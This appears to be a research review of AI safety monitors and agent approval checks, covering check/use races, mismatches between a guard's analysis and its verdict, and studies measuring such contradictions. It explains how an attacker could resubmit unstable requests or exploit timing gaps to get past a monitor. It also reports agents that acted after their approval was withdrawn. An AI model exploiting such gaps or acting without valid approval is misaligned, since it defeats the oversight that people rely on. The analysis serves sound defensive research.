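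An approval can also cover too much. In one of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, each approval applied to a whole record, so a change to a field the agent had not read caused the system to refuse legitimate writes.

A system has to check that an approval is still valid, even when the action exactly matches what was approved. In Santos-Grueiro's leading example, an agent prepares to deploy software, and the owner then withdraws permission. The software and its destination are unchanged, so every digest matches and the deployment goes ahead without permission.

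These checks must also all apply to the same approval. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the owner grants approval 4 for that version but later withdraws it. Approval 3 is still active and version 8 is current, so a program that checks these two facts separately would allow the change, even though no active approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro's system requires a single approval to meet every condition.

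### Checking again before acting

When no atomic operation exists, a system can repeat the check immediately before it acts. Jiang and colleagues added this defence to an agent from OpenAI by recording every relevant change to a page while the agent planned, and cancelling the action if there were any. They ran 14 test cases ten times each. Without the defence, the page changes misled the agent in all 14, and a warning in its instructions did not help. With the defence, none of the changes succeeded, and the check added less than 0.05 seconds to each action.

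A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained, compared with around ten seconds of planning. Jiang and colleagues argue that exploiting it would be impractical because a web page cannot predict when the agent will finish planning. Their argument is plausible for a remote website, but Watson's attacks succeeded in gaps thousands of times shorter because he could observe the timing. Santos-Grueiro found the same limit when he controlled the timing himself. A second check caught every approval the owner had withdrawn before it ran, but missed every one withdrawn afterwards.

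A repeated check can also raise false alarms. Many websites constantly refresh their advertisements, and each refresh may stop an agent needlessly. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes the same difficulty for desktop agents, where more than three seconds pass between the screenshot and the click. Comparing entire screenshots catches large changes but reacts to harmless animations, while comparing only the area around the click misses changes elsewhere. The paper's proposed defence therefore combines several comparisons.

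Leaving the second check to the agent's own judgement is less reliable. Santos-Grueiro gave five language models tasks in which the owner withdrew approval or changed a relevant fact partway through. The instructions allowed the agent to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 such tasks without authority when nobody told it about the change, but only one when it received a notice. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the number fell only from 26 to 15, mostly because the model had often sent the final request before the notice could arrive.

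Shraga and colleagues avoid a second check by giving each approval a limited lifetime. They divide the distance between the current value and the safety limit, m, by the average recent change per step, v:

lifetime = m / v

Suppose a network may lose at most 10% of its packets, currently loses 6%, and its loss rate has recently changed by about one percentage point per step. The approval then lasts four steps, and if the action would take effect after eight, the system uses a fallback instead. In the five simulations, this reduced the share of approvals that expired before use to between 0% and 1.8%. In the sensor network, it did so without reducing average performance, whereas a fixed deadline for every approval did reduce it. The estimate assumes that the near future resembles the recent past, so a sudden jump can still invalidate an approval within its lifetime.

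## Whether these flaws have a counterpart in reasoning monitors

In CouchDB, two parsers derived different privileges from the same record. In xterm, one file name referred first to one file and then to another. Each system was unsafe because it relied on two things matching when they did not. A reasoning monitor's analysis and verdict should also match, and an attacker might be able to exploit a mismatch between them.

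### The argument in four premises

The case for treating this mismatch as a security flaw in its own right has four premises:

1. The analysis and the verdict can disagree.
2. The system acts on the label alone.
3. Outside input, such as a user's message or a web page, can make harmful disagreement more frequent.
4. Causing such disagreement is easier than misleading the analysis.

If all four hold, an attacker can target the gap between analysis and verdict separately from the analysis itself, and a defender who improves only the analysis will not close that gap. If only the first two hold, the gap causes occasional errors that an attacker cannot control.

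Wang and colleagues found both under-enforcement and over-enforcement in a guard they had trained on written rationales, which is enough to show that a monitor's analysis and verdict can disagree. How often this happens is still an open question. Only a different design could rule it out, no matter how many consistent outputs a monitor produces. For example, ordinary software could compute the label from the analysis.

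A system's code usually shows whether it acts on the label alone, as the sample programs from Triton AI and Mozilla.ai do. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard that makes several predictions about the same text, including whether the text is safe, which category of harm it falls under and whether it uses a jailbreak technique. If any of these indicates a problem, the final verdict is "unsafe". GLiGuard combines labels, but a developer could apply the same rule to a monitor whose analysis names a category of harm. The rule can change a verdict from "safe" to "unsafe" but not the reverse, so it cannot lower recall or the false-positive rate.

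The claim about outside input needs a controlled comparison. Researchers would have to test the same harmful requests with and without the material that the attacker controls. A rise in missed attacks would not be enough, because a monitor can miss a harmful request in two ways:

P(safe) = P(analysis misses the violation, safe) + P(analysis finds the violation, safe)

Only an increase in the last term supports the premise. If the attack raised the total only by making the monitor misread requests, it would be deceiving the monitor in the ordinary way.

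Finding that a monitor's verdict rarely disagrees with its analysis on everyday traffic would not refute the premise. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses. According to MITRE's *Error Conditions, Return Values, Status Codes*, when functions return wrong results, they mostly do so in conditions that are rare in normal use, presumably because developers have already fixed the bugs that common conditions reveal. An attacker can sometimes create the rare conditions deliberately.

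The last premise compares two kinds of attack, so evidence about only one kind cannot show whether it is true. Suppose 100 attempts to shift only the label succeed five times, while 100 attempts to distort the analysis, which take the same effort, succeed 40 times. An attacker could then exploit the inconsistency between analysis and label, but would do better to start with the analysis. That could change if developers made the analysis much harder to distort without making the label harder to shift.

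A similar distinction applies to guards that write no analysis. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) separate guards that never internally represented a request's harmful content from guards that did but still returned "safe". They argue that further training on verdicts can help only if the guard has represented the content. Their instrument for reading two guards' internal states at first seemed to work in 17 of 19 test conditions on one guard and 12 of 19 on the other, but much of what it detected was prompt length. After they controlled for this and other false signals, at most four conditions remained on each guard. The remaining results are correlational, so they do not establish that the guards could have used the information in reaching their verdicts.

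### Four gaps with the same result

A mismatch between analysis and verdict is easy to confuse with other failures around a monitor. Suppose that a shop lets its AI agent grant refunds of up to $100. A customer asks for a refund, and the shop wrongly pays $1,500. Any of four gaps could be responsible:

| Where the mismatch lies | What happens | Conventional relative |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor and the main model read the input differently | The customer writes "1.500 dollars", which the monitor reads as one and a half dollars and the main model as fifteen hundred | Parser differential |
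| The analysis and the verdict disagree | The monitor writes that $1,500 exceeds the limit, then labels the request "safe" | Wrong status code, in part |
| Software misreads the verdict | The monitor's label is "unsafe", but the program that extracts it records "safe" | Incorrect check of a return value |
| The approved action changes before it runs | The monitor approves a refund of $15, and the amount becomes $1,500 before payment | Check/use flaw |

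Differences in reading the input fall under *CWE-436*, MITRE's entry on interpretation conflicts. Its parent category covers faulty interaction between components that each behave correctly. The entry's October 2026 revision lists a separate subcategory for parser differentials. MITRE mostly finds these conflicts in firewalls, antivirus programs and other intermediaries that filter traffic according to how they expect another program to behave. A monitor in front of a language model does the same job. A person and a model can also read the same input differently. Von Hippel and Miyazono's *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* cites configuration files with hidden characters that caused AI systems to generate malicious code.

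No conventional software flaw exactly matches a disagreement between a monitor's analysis and its verdict. The closest is MITRE's entry on wrong status codes, which covers functions that return an incorrect result without signalling an error. The rest of the program may then assume that an unsafe action is safe. One of MITRE's examples is Apple's "goto fail" bug, in which a misplaced jump instruction skipped part of the certificate validation but the function still returned a success status. Apple's program had not identified any certificate as bad, because it never completed the check, whereas in under-enforcement the monitor has already written down the violation when it produces the wrong label.

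MITRE's *CWE-253* covers software that misinterprets a correct result. In its example, a program requests memory and treats only a negative return value as a failure. The function returns zero on failure, so the program continues as though it had the memory. Language models add a difficulty because, as von Hippel and Miyazono point out, a parser cannot assume anything about the text they produce.

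A check/use flaw can let the system do something nobody approved even when the monitor's analysis, its label and the software's reading of that label are all correct.

Fixing one gap does not fix the others. A strict output format could stop a program from misreading "unsafe", but it would still pass along a "safe" verdict that contradicts the monitor's analysis, without raising an error.

Researchers who study LLM judges also use "inconsistency" to mean contradictions between separate verdicts. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) examines judges that gave one answer the higher score but failed to prefer it in a direct comparison, or that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, scores and direct comparisons conflicted for 23.32% of pairs. Such conflicts only show up across two or more judgements, whereas a monitor can contradict its own analysis within a single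 output.

### Consistency, accuracy and faithfulness

A verdict is consistent if it follows from the written analysis, and accurate if it is the right decision. An analysis is faithful if it reflects what caused the verdict. Suppose that a policy prohibits forged documents but allows props for plays, and a user wants a forged doctor's note to show an employer. The table gives four invented analyses, each followed by the verdict "safe", which is wrong in every case:

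| Analysis | Does "safe" follow? | Is the analysis faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| "The user wants a forged doctor's note. The policy prohibits this." | No | No |
| "The user wants help writing to a doctor. No rule applies." | Yes | Unknown |
| "A forged note is prohibited, but this one is a prop for a play, which the policy allows." | Yes | Unknown |
| "The note names no real clinic, so it is not a forgery." (In fact, a line describing the user as a doctor tipped the verdict.) | Yes | No |

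Only the forged-note analysis that ends in a prohibition plainly contradicts its verdict. The analysis about writing to a doctor contains an ordinary misreading, and its verdict matches that misreading. If that analysis is faithful, it is useful despite the error because it shows the developer what the monitor misread.

The analysis about a play is harder to classify, because it identifies the violation and then argues it away. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, offer a rule for such cases. They determine the stance of each part of an output, meaning the answer that it supports. For an earlier part u and a later part v, the output is continuous if

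stance(u) = stance(v), or v identifies and justifies the change

The analysis about the play satisfies this rule because it names the exception, but it would not have if it had ended with "on balance, this is fine". When Han and colleagues apply the rule, they treat the reasoning as one block, so they can miss a reversal within it. If the user invented the play, the attack worked by misleading the analysis, so its success would not support the claim that the label is a separate target.

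To detect the problem in the analysis about the clinic, one would have to remove the line about the user being a doctor and run the monitor again, because reading the analysis would not reveal it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on six LLM judges, which chose the better of two answers and gave a reason. They labelled one answer as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o had a verdict shift rate of 30%, and its reasons never mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B had a rate of 32%, although 57% of its reasons mentioned the dates. The judges were older models and had to give their choice before their reason, so the reason could not have influenced the choice. A monitor that writes its analysis first may behave differently.

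Irrelevant information can also distort the explanation. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes judges whose verdicts and explanations both align with cues unrelated to the text under review. Because the two then agree, a check for contradictions finds none.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out conditions for faithful reasoning. Each step must matter, so a statement is irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the monitor's label unchanged. The verdict must also depend on the analysis, and the analysis must disclose every critical cause. The reasoning should be sound too, but they do not apply this condition strictly because a model can itself reason badly. They also describe models that reach an answer through a memorised shortcut while writing a coherent, conventional argument. Finding such a shortcut requires access to the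 model's internals, because the text may contain no contradiction.

Consistency is therefore necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Han and colleagues count every inconsistent output as unfaithful, but to count as faithful, a consistent output must also pass a causal test, in which they insert opposing reasoning and see whether the model's reasoning or answer changes. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes the same point about arithmetic, where a consistent chain may be genuine step-by-step reasoning or an explanation after the fact. Accuracy is a poor substitute for either consistency or faithfulness. After controlling for model and task, Han and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between accuracy and faithfulness.

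Researchers disagree about whether any test of outputs can establish faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that the usual tests show only that a model's outputs are consistent with each other, because they ignore its internal computation. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that a change to the input that alters the answer probabilities reveals something real about the model's reasoning, which researchers can then look for in the explanation. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) treats faithfulness tests as tests of self-consistency, and describes one that alters the factors a model called decisive and checks whether its behaviour changes accordingly. All of these tests need repeated runs or access to the model's internals, so they are more demanding than comparing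 one analysis with its label.

Comparing an analysis with its label also produces borderline cases. *AdaGuard* (2026), a study of guards that apply custom policies, grades how strongly the analysis supports the conclusion. A conclusion scores near the bottom if someone could reverse it without changing any earlier step, and at the top if it is the only one the premises allow. A vague analysis followed by "safe" may belong near the bottom even if it contains no contradiction. A researcher who counts all weakly supported verdicts as disagreements will therefore report a higher rate than one who counts only contradictions.

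### Limits of the analogy

CouchDB's two parsers were separate programs, and they disagreed about a repeated key every time. In a reasoning monitor, a single model usually interprets the input and writes both the analysis and the verdict. If the software samples tokens at random, the same request can produce a contradictory output on one run and a consistent output on the next. If the chance of a contradiction were 1% per attempt and the attempts were independent, an attacker who could repeat a request 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one contradictory output.

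The label also doesn't show how close the decision was. *TrustJudge* proves that a judge can give the same discrete score from different underlying probabilities. Likewise, a "safe" label might have had a probability of 51% or 99%.

The standard fix for a parser differential is to have both components use the same parser. This fix has no obvious equivalent for reasoning monitors, because the same model already produces both the analysis and the label.

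Another difference is that a monitor's analysis is part of the input to its verdict, whereas neither of CouchDB's parsers received the other's result. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes by which a prompt can affect an answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. A correct analysis should make a wrong verdict less likely, but an attacker's text might still affect the verdict directly.

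The relative strength of the two routes determines how good the analogy is. If the analysis has little influence on the label, then analysis and label resemble separate readings of the same input, as in a parser differential. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that generating new reasoning changed only 2.5% of one guard's verdicts on text, and suggests that the verdict was largely settled before the reasoning began. The verdicts would also be stable if the new reasoning kept reaching the same conclusion, so this test alone cannot show that the reasoning has little influence.

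Another difference is that monitors have no specification that settles the right reading, whereas language-theoretic security requires a formally defined language. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) supplies one in theory by modelling a policy as an exact set of forbidden outputs, but real policies are written in ordinary prose. Careful wording can help. A second study titled *AdaGuard* (2026) points out that a rule against attempting an operation and a rule against completing it can give different verdicts on the same failed attempt. A rule against "misusing" the operation would leave the case open. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete or ambiguous policies may cause failures even with their own detailed list of harms.

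### What carries over

Defenders of the analogy can reply that a safety decision still depends on two representations agreeing, whatever produced them. Let F(R) be the decision that a careful reader would draw from the analysis. The dangerous case is

F(R) = block, Y = allow, and the system acts on Y

This has the same form as a parser differential. It can also mislead people who review the system later, as RealSecure's replayed sessions could. A reviewer who reads only a monitor's analysis may conclude that the monitor stopped a request that it let through.

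Differential testing remains useful for the same reason. A researcher can compare an analysis with its label without knowing the right verdict, but someone must first decide what the analysis supports. Han and colleagues used a language model for this and compared its readings with those of graduate students. The model's F1 was high, at 0.952, but it still made some errors. If real contradictions are rare, even a few misread analyses could distort their measured rate.

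Von Hippel and Miyazono claim more broadly that the security of AI systems built on language models is inherently a language-theoretic problem. Their argument concerns structured outputs and tool calls, where software can check text against a formal rule. It applies to errors in how a program reads a monitor's label, but not to inconsistency between the label and the analysis. A grammar can require a monitor to print either "safe" or "unsafe", but it cannot determine which one the analysis supports.

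The reply also leaves open how easily an attacker could cause a contradiction. CouchDB's developers could trace the flaw to a fixed rule about repeated keys, and a record that exploited it worked every time. One contradictory output from a monitor does not show what caused it or whether a similar input would cause another, so testing the premises about outside input and relative ease requires experiments on monitors themselves.

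## How often analysis and verdict disagree

Several studies from 2026 measured how often a model's explanation and its verdict disagree without an attack. One tested guards. The others tested LLM judges that assessed computer programs or written answers, so their results apply less directly to monitors. In each of the main studies, a second language model read the explanation and decided whether it supported the verdict.

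### Consistency scores for guards

In *ConsisGuard*, Wang and colleagues scored guards' outputs out of 10 on each of their two requirements for a reasoning guard. Policy grounding, S_pg, rates how well the analysis applies the policy, and decision entailment, S_de, rates how well the verdict follows from the analysis. A weighted sum combines the two into policy execution consistency:

S_pec = λ × S_pg + (1 − λ) × S_de

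The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and Wang and colleagues do not state the value they used. Suppose an analysis correctly explains why a request is an attempt at fraud and earns 9 for grounding, but the label is "unharmful", which earns 2 for entailment. With λ = 0.5, the total is 5.5. With λ = 0.8, it is 7.6, which makes the contradiction look like a minor defect.

The total also mixes two different failures. If an analysis misreads the request (2 for grounding) but the verdict follows from that analysis (9 for entailment), the total with equal weights is again 5.5, even though the analysis and verdict agree.

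Decision entailment alone is a better guide, but its score reflects more than contradictions. An output whose analysis and label reach opposite conclusions scores between 1 and 3. The auditor also deducts two points for each type of harm the analysis missed, and three if the label is "harmful" only because of one neutral word. For an "unharmful" label, the analysis must rule out every possible harm. An output can therefore lose points for an incomplete analysis even when the analysis agrees with the label.

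Wang and colleagues sorted outputs into groups by their total score and found that groups with lower consistency also had lower F1. This would be expected if guards often err by contradicting themselves, but there are other possible explanations. A guard that misapplies the policy gets a low grounding score and will probably choose the wrong label too, so part of the link comes from how the score is defined. Difficult requests could also lower both measures. In one comparison, a guard trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse outputs, had higher consistency on prompts than ConsisGuard (9.65 against 9.36) but a lower F1 (80.69 against 81.58).

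The averages do not show how often contradictions occur. Before this training, the seven-billion-parameter base model averaged 8.02 on prompts. That average could come from outputs that all scored about 8, with no serious contradictions, or from 78% scoring 10 and 22% scoring 1. Wang and colleagues report under-enforcement and over-enforcement separately, but only in a chart. The chart's values also depend on a cut-off for decision entailment, which the team chose using validation data.

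The baseline varies as well. The base model scores 8.02 for prompts and 8.42 for replies in one table, but 8.39 and 8.50 in another. Its F1 scores are identical in both tables, so the difference probably comes from the scoring, not the guard. ConsisGuard's score for prompts hardly changes (9.39 and 9.36), so its improvement over the base model is 1.37 points in one table and 0.97 in the other. Wang and colleagues do not name the model that did the scoring. They warn that the scores may reflect that model's biases and advise against treating them as ground truth.

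### Contradictions in code review

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, counted contradictions between models' rationales and their verdicts. They paired each of over 700 programming tasks from three benchmarks with a correct program and a faulty one, making over 1,400 instances. Five models read the task description and a program, and answered whether the program met the requirement. Two of the three prompts also asked for a rationale. GPT-4o then compared each rationale with the verdict and labelled it consistent, contradictory or unclear, under instructions to ignore whether the program was actually correct.

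| Model | Contradictions | Main direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | 93% were rejections with a favourable rationale |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | 88% were approvals with a fault-finding rationale |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 73% were approvals with a fault-finding rationale |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 158 | 72% were approvals with a fault-finding rationale |

The fifth model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was more evenly balanced. If these models had been monitors, the approvals would have been under-enforcement and the rejections over-enforcement. Jin and Chen conclude that the direction depends on the model, so a developer could not assume that a monitor's contradictions are mostly harmless or mostly dangerous.

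The pattern partly reflects how often each model rejects programs. When GPT-4o had to explain its verdicts, it rejected every faulty program in MBPP, the largest of the three benchmarks, and 74.1% of the correct ones. Rejections made up about 87% of its verdicts there, so they would have made up most of its contradictions even if it had contradicted approvals and rejections at the same rate. Rejection rates don't explain the other models' results. Under the same prompt, Gemini approved about 38% of the MBPP programs and Llama only about 4%, yet approvals made up most of the contradictions for both. Llama's rationale was far more likely to argue against the verdict when it approved a program than when it rejected one.

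The wording of the longer prompt may have contributed to this. It called for an explanation, and then a corrected program, only if the answer was no, so a model that answered yes had no reason to write a rationale unless it had found something to criticise. The approvals that came with a rationale may therefore have been unusually likely to contain criticism.

The same prompt makes it hard to turn the counts into rates. If each model had written a rationale for every instance under both prompts, it would have written over 2,800, and contradictions would make up about 2% of GPT-4o's rationales and between 5% and 6% of Mistral's. The models wrote fewer, so the true shares are probably higher.

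The choice of how to count unclear rationales matters even more for some models. Across the two prompts, the auditor found 313 of Gemini's rationales contradictory or unclear, and more than half of those were only unclear. It found 63 for GPT-4o, nearly all of them contradictory. Counting unclear rationales as disagreements would therefore more than double Gemini's disagreement rate but barely change GPT-4o's.

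GPT-4o audited the models' rationales, including its own. It found fewer contradictions in its own rationales than in those of Gemini, Llama or Mistral, but it may have judged explanations in its own style more leniently. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the counts are weak evidence of how often a current model contradicts itself.

Jin and Chen also checked whether the rationales described the faults correctly. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a faulty program in the HumanEval benchmark, its rationale matched the visible symptom, usually a wrong result, in 98.2% of cases, but it matched the type of bug in only 59.1%.

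### Putting the verdict first

The models in the code-review study had to give their answer before their rationale, so a contradiction between the two means that the rationale failed to support the answer, not that the model reached a verdict against its own prior analysis.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of a judge's critique and verdict affects how consistent they are. Two small judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met specific criteria, such as mentioning a side effect. They wrote either a critique followed by a verdict of true or false, or the verdict followed by the critique. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, read the answer, criterion, critique and verdict, and decided whether the critique supported the verdict. Consistency was higher with the verdict first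 in seven of the eight combinations of two judges, two subjects and two models writing the answers.

This looks like an argument for putting the verdict first, but the two orders produce different kinds of text. Let X be the case, R the critique and Y the verdict. A language model generates text from left to right, so the probability of a given output is

critique first: P(R | X) × P(Y | X, R)

verdict first: P(Y | X) × P(R | X, Y)

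When the verdict comes first, the model chooses it from the case alone and then writes a critique with that verdict already in view. The easiest way to continue is to justify the choice. A judge that picked its verdicts by tossing a coin and then wrote a good defence of each one would score 100% for consistency. High consistency in this format may therefore mean that the model is rationalising a decision it has already made.

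The accuracy results fit this reading better than they fit an improvement in reasoning. Zhang and colleagues compared both formats with a third, in which the judge gave only a verdict. The verdict-first format was the most accurate of the three in five of the eight settings. But it also made the judges readier to say "true" than the critique-first format did, so they recognised more of the criteria that an answer met and fewer of those it failed.

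Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critique can anchor a weak judge's verdict, and that giving the verdict first avoids this. They say this may explain why models trained on verdict-first judgements performed better. Anchoring does not explain the difference in consistency, because a verdict anchored to a mistaken critique still agrees with it. Anchoring alone would make the critique-first format more consistent.

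There are two other possible explanations. The small judges may sometimes have written a critique and then failed to follow it, which is the failure that matters for a monitor. Or their critiques may have been vaguer, since a judge that has already committed to a verdict may write more specific ones. The auditor had to mark a critique as inconsistent if it was too vague to support the verdict. Zhang and colleagues report one combined share, so we can't distinguish between these explanations from their data.

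True-or-false verdicts also agreed with their critiques more often than scores from 0 to 10 did, again in seven of eight settings. Assessing all the criteria in a single call made the three-billion-parameter judge substantially less consistent, while the results for GPT-OSS-20B were mixed. This is a reason for caution with small monitors that return labels for many categories at once.

Some guards already list the verdict first. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a guard for several kinds of media that outputs a safety judgement, then the categories of violation, then a critique. The paper presents the critique as an intermediate step in the decision. But if the guard generates its output in that order, the critique comes after the judgement and can't influence it, even if the two agree.

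Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, points out that a reasoning model may not decide on the fields of its answer in the order it writes them. It may write the verdict first after a long hidden analysis, or write it last after settling on it before the visible analysis began. The two formulas above describe the order of everything the model generates, so they apply to a reasoning model only if R includes the hidden reasoning.

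Singh therefore tested an arrangement that anyone can observe from outside. A judge first recorded the relevant evidence about two competing answers. A second call then chose between the answers using only that record, so its verdict rested entirely on the written analysis. Over 24,000 judgements by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, covering several formats, this separation lowered agreement with human preferences by 4 to 6 percentage points compared with doing both steps in a single call. The choice also depended more on which answer came first. The written record apparently left out information that the judges needed.

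Writing an explanation first can still be useful. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges normally explained themselves before deciding. When they were told to give only a decision, their scores for single answers generally agreed less with their choices between pairs of answers on the easier questions. On the harder questions, this agreement often fell sharply for weaker models, but stayed stable or improved slightly for a few of the strongest. These results measure consistency between separate judgements, not between an explanation and its own verdict.

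A verdict can match its analysis and still be wrong, whichever is written first. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with human annotators who had chosen between pairs of answers in seven languages and written down their reasons. The judges wrote their rationales before their verdicts, and their rationales often supported their verdicts even where the annotators disagreed with those verdicts. Asking for a rationale did not consistently bring the judges' verdicts closer to the human ones.

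### Agreement with a stated verdict line

A September 2026 study of software vulnerabilities covers the largest set of recent models. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested 68 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3. The models examined 1,000 pairs of functions (short pieces of code), each pair consisting of a function with a security flaw and the same function after its developers had fixed it. The model had to begin its answer with either "Verdict: vulnerable" or "Verdict: not vulnerable" and then briefly justify the verdict.

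To test whether a benchmark's results depend on how researchers extract the verdict, Cichoń and Dmitruk had three open models read every output and report whether the analysis concluded that the function was vulnerable. For the median model, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B each agreed with the verdict line on 99.9% of outputs, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 96.8%. In a separate check on seven models, including the three open models, three commercial auditors agreed with the verdict line on 99.2% to 100% of outputs.

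The very low rate of self-contradiction that these figures suggest for current models is probably an underestimate. Cichoń and Dmitruk do not mention removing the verdict line from the text that the auditors read. If it was left in, an auditor could match the verdict by copying it. The verdict also came first, as in the code-review study, so the models may have written their justifications to fit it.

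One exception was a version of GPT-OSS-20B altered to remove its refusals by deleting the internal direction associated with them. It wrote "vulnerable" for both functions in 99% of pairs, but the three auditors agreed with its verdict line on only 63% to 66% of outputs. Since that line nearly always read "vulnerable", the analysis in the remaining third must usually have pointed to "not vulnerable", which corresponds to over-enforcement.

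This model's analyses were also more informative than its labels. Cichoń and Dmitruk count a pair as correct if the model flags the flawed function and clears the fixed one. The altered model got 0.6% of pairs right when scored by its verdict line, and between 16% and 18% when scored by the auditors' readings of its analyses. The original GPT-OSS-20B got 21.3% when scored by its verdict line. The alteration had apparently damaged the step from analysis to label much more than the analysis itself.

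Removing refusals does not always have this effect. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested eight models with refusals removed, and seven told flawed functions from fixed ones about as well as the originals did. The eighth model's results also show that the auditors did not always copy the verdict line, at least when the text below it plainly disagreed.

The auditors differed in how they read the analyses. When GPT-OSS-120B disagreed with a verdict line, it almost always classified the analysis as "vulnerable" when the verdict was "not vulnerable". For Qwen3.6-27B, one of the strongest open models, most of these disagreements were on functions that developers had already fixed. GPT-OSS-120B's readings lowered GPT-5.2's share of correct pairs from 11.1% to 6.4%. It may have detected doubts in the analyses that the other auditors missed, which would be evidence of under-enforcement, or it may have wrongly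 treated a discussion of possible flaws as a conclusion that one existed.

Some auditors also gave verdicts on empty outputs. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that Grok 4.3 answered "not vulnerable" for all 86 empty outputs it received. An auditor that is asked for a yes or no, with no "unclear" option, can therefore give a verdict that the text does not support.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

It would be convenient to average these results into one estimate of how often a monitor contradicts itself. The studies measured different things:

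| Task | Auditor | What lowers consistency | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying prompts and replies as harmful | An unnamed model | Contradictions, missed harms and misapplied policy | Average score out of 10 |
| Checking programs against a requirement | GPT-4o | Contradictions, with unclear rationales counted separately | Number of cases per model |
| Checking answers against criteria | GPT-OSS-120B | Contradictions and vague critiques | Share of judgements |
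| Finding security flaws | Three open and three commercial models | A reading that differs from the verdict line | Share of outputs with a verdict line |

The same model's analysis and verdict could disagree less often in vulnerability detection than when it works as a guard. A function either has a known flaw or does not, but a safety policy leaves room for argument, so an analysis of a borderline request may discuss both sides at length.

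The auditor's mistakes become part of the measured rate. Let p be the true share of contradictory outputs, s the share of those that the auditor catches, and f the share of consistent outputs that it wrongly flags. Then

measured rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose that 1% of outputs are contradictory and the auditor catches 95% of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the consistent outputs, the measured rate is about 1.05%, close to the truth. If it wrongly flags 3%, the measured rate is about 3.9%, and about three quarters of the flagged outputs are consistent. In the vulnerability study, changing the auditor moved the median rate of disagreement from 0.1% to 3.2% on the same outputs. To correct for the auditor's errors, researchers would need to estimate its catch rate and false-flag rate by having people read a sample of outputs, including many that the auditor had passed.

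Measuring agreement across all outputs can hide the failures that matter most. For example, suppose a guard processes 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its analysis finds the violation in 90 of the harmful requests, but it labels nine of those 90 "safe". If there are no other contradictions, analysis and verdict agree on 99.91% of all outputs, even though the guard lets through 10% of the harmful requests that its own analysis identified.

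## Whether the analysis determines the verdict

An analysis and a verdict can agree even if neither influences the other. One guard might detect fraud in a request before writing its analysis, and that detection might produce both the analysis and the "harmful" label. The label would be the same whatever the analysis contained. Another guard might detect the fraud only by writing the analysis. Both would score perfectly for consistency, but to change the second guard's label, an attacker would usually have to make its analysis wrong first.

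Researchers have used four kinds of test to tell such guards apart:

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Draw a new analysis of the same input | Does the verdict vary as the wording of the analysis varies? |
| Remove the analysis | Does the model decide differently without one? |
| Replace the analysis | Does the verdict follow the new text? |
| Read the model's internal state | Can a researcher predict the verdict before the analysis is complete? |

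### Drawing the analysis again

When a guard samples its words at random, it writes a somewhat different analysis each time it receives the same request. The flip rate is the probability that two independently drawn analyses, R and R′, lead to different verdicts:

φ = P(Y(R) ≠ Y(R′))

Suppose a guard processes one request five times and answers "harmful" four times and "unharmful" once. Five runs make ten pairs, and the "unharmful" run disagrees with the other four, so the flip rate for this request is 40%. If six requests in 100 split this way and the other 94 always get the same verdict, the flip rate over all 100 is 2.4%.

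*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* measured the 2.5% flip rate by sampling a three-billion-parameter guard for text and images five times per input. The rate on images was 7.8%. The length of the analysis had almost no relation to whether the verdict was correct (a correlation of −0.03).

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) reports a similar test on a text guard. Taking a majority vote over several redrawn analyses changed the verdict on 5.08% of inputs. This figure is not comparable with a flip rate, which measures how often pairs of runs disagree. For the request that split four to one, a single run differs from the majority 20% of the time, but 40% of pairs disagree.

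An average flip rate can also hide the requests most useful to an attacker. In the invented example, the guard's overall flip rate is only 2.4%, but anyone who kept resubmitting one of the six unstable requests would get an "unharmful" verdict after about five attempts.

### Why a low flip rate is weak evidence

Both papers infer from these low rates that the analysis mostly justifies a decision the guard has already made. But the rates would also be low if the analysis determined the verdict and each new analysis reached the same conclusion. For example, one guard might ignore its analysis while another copies the analysis's conclusion into the label. If each writes five analyses of an obvious phishing request and all of them call it fraud, both guards answer "harmful" five times and have a flip rate of zero. Their verdicts would differ only after an unusual analysis, such as one that called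 the request harmless. Normal sampling may never produce such an analysis, but an attacker's input might.

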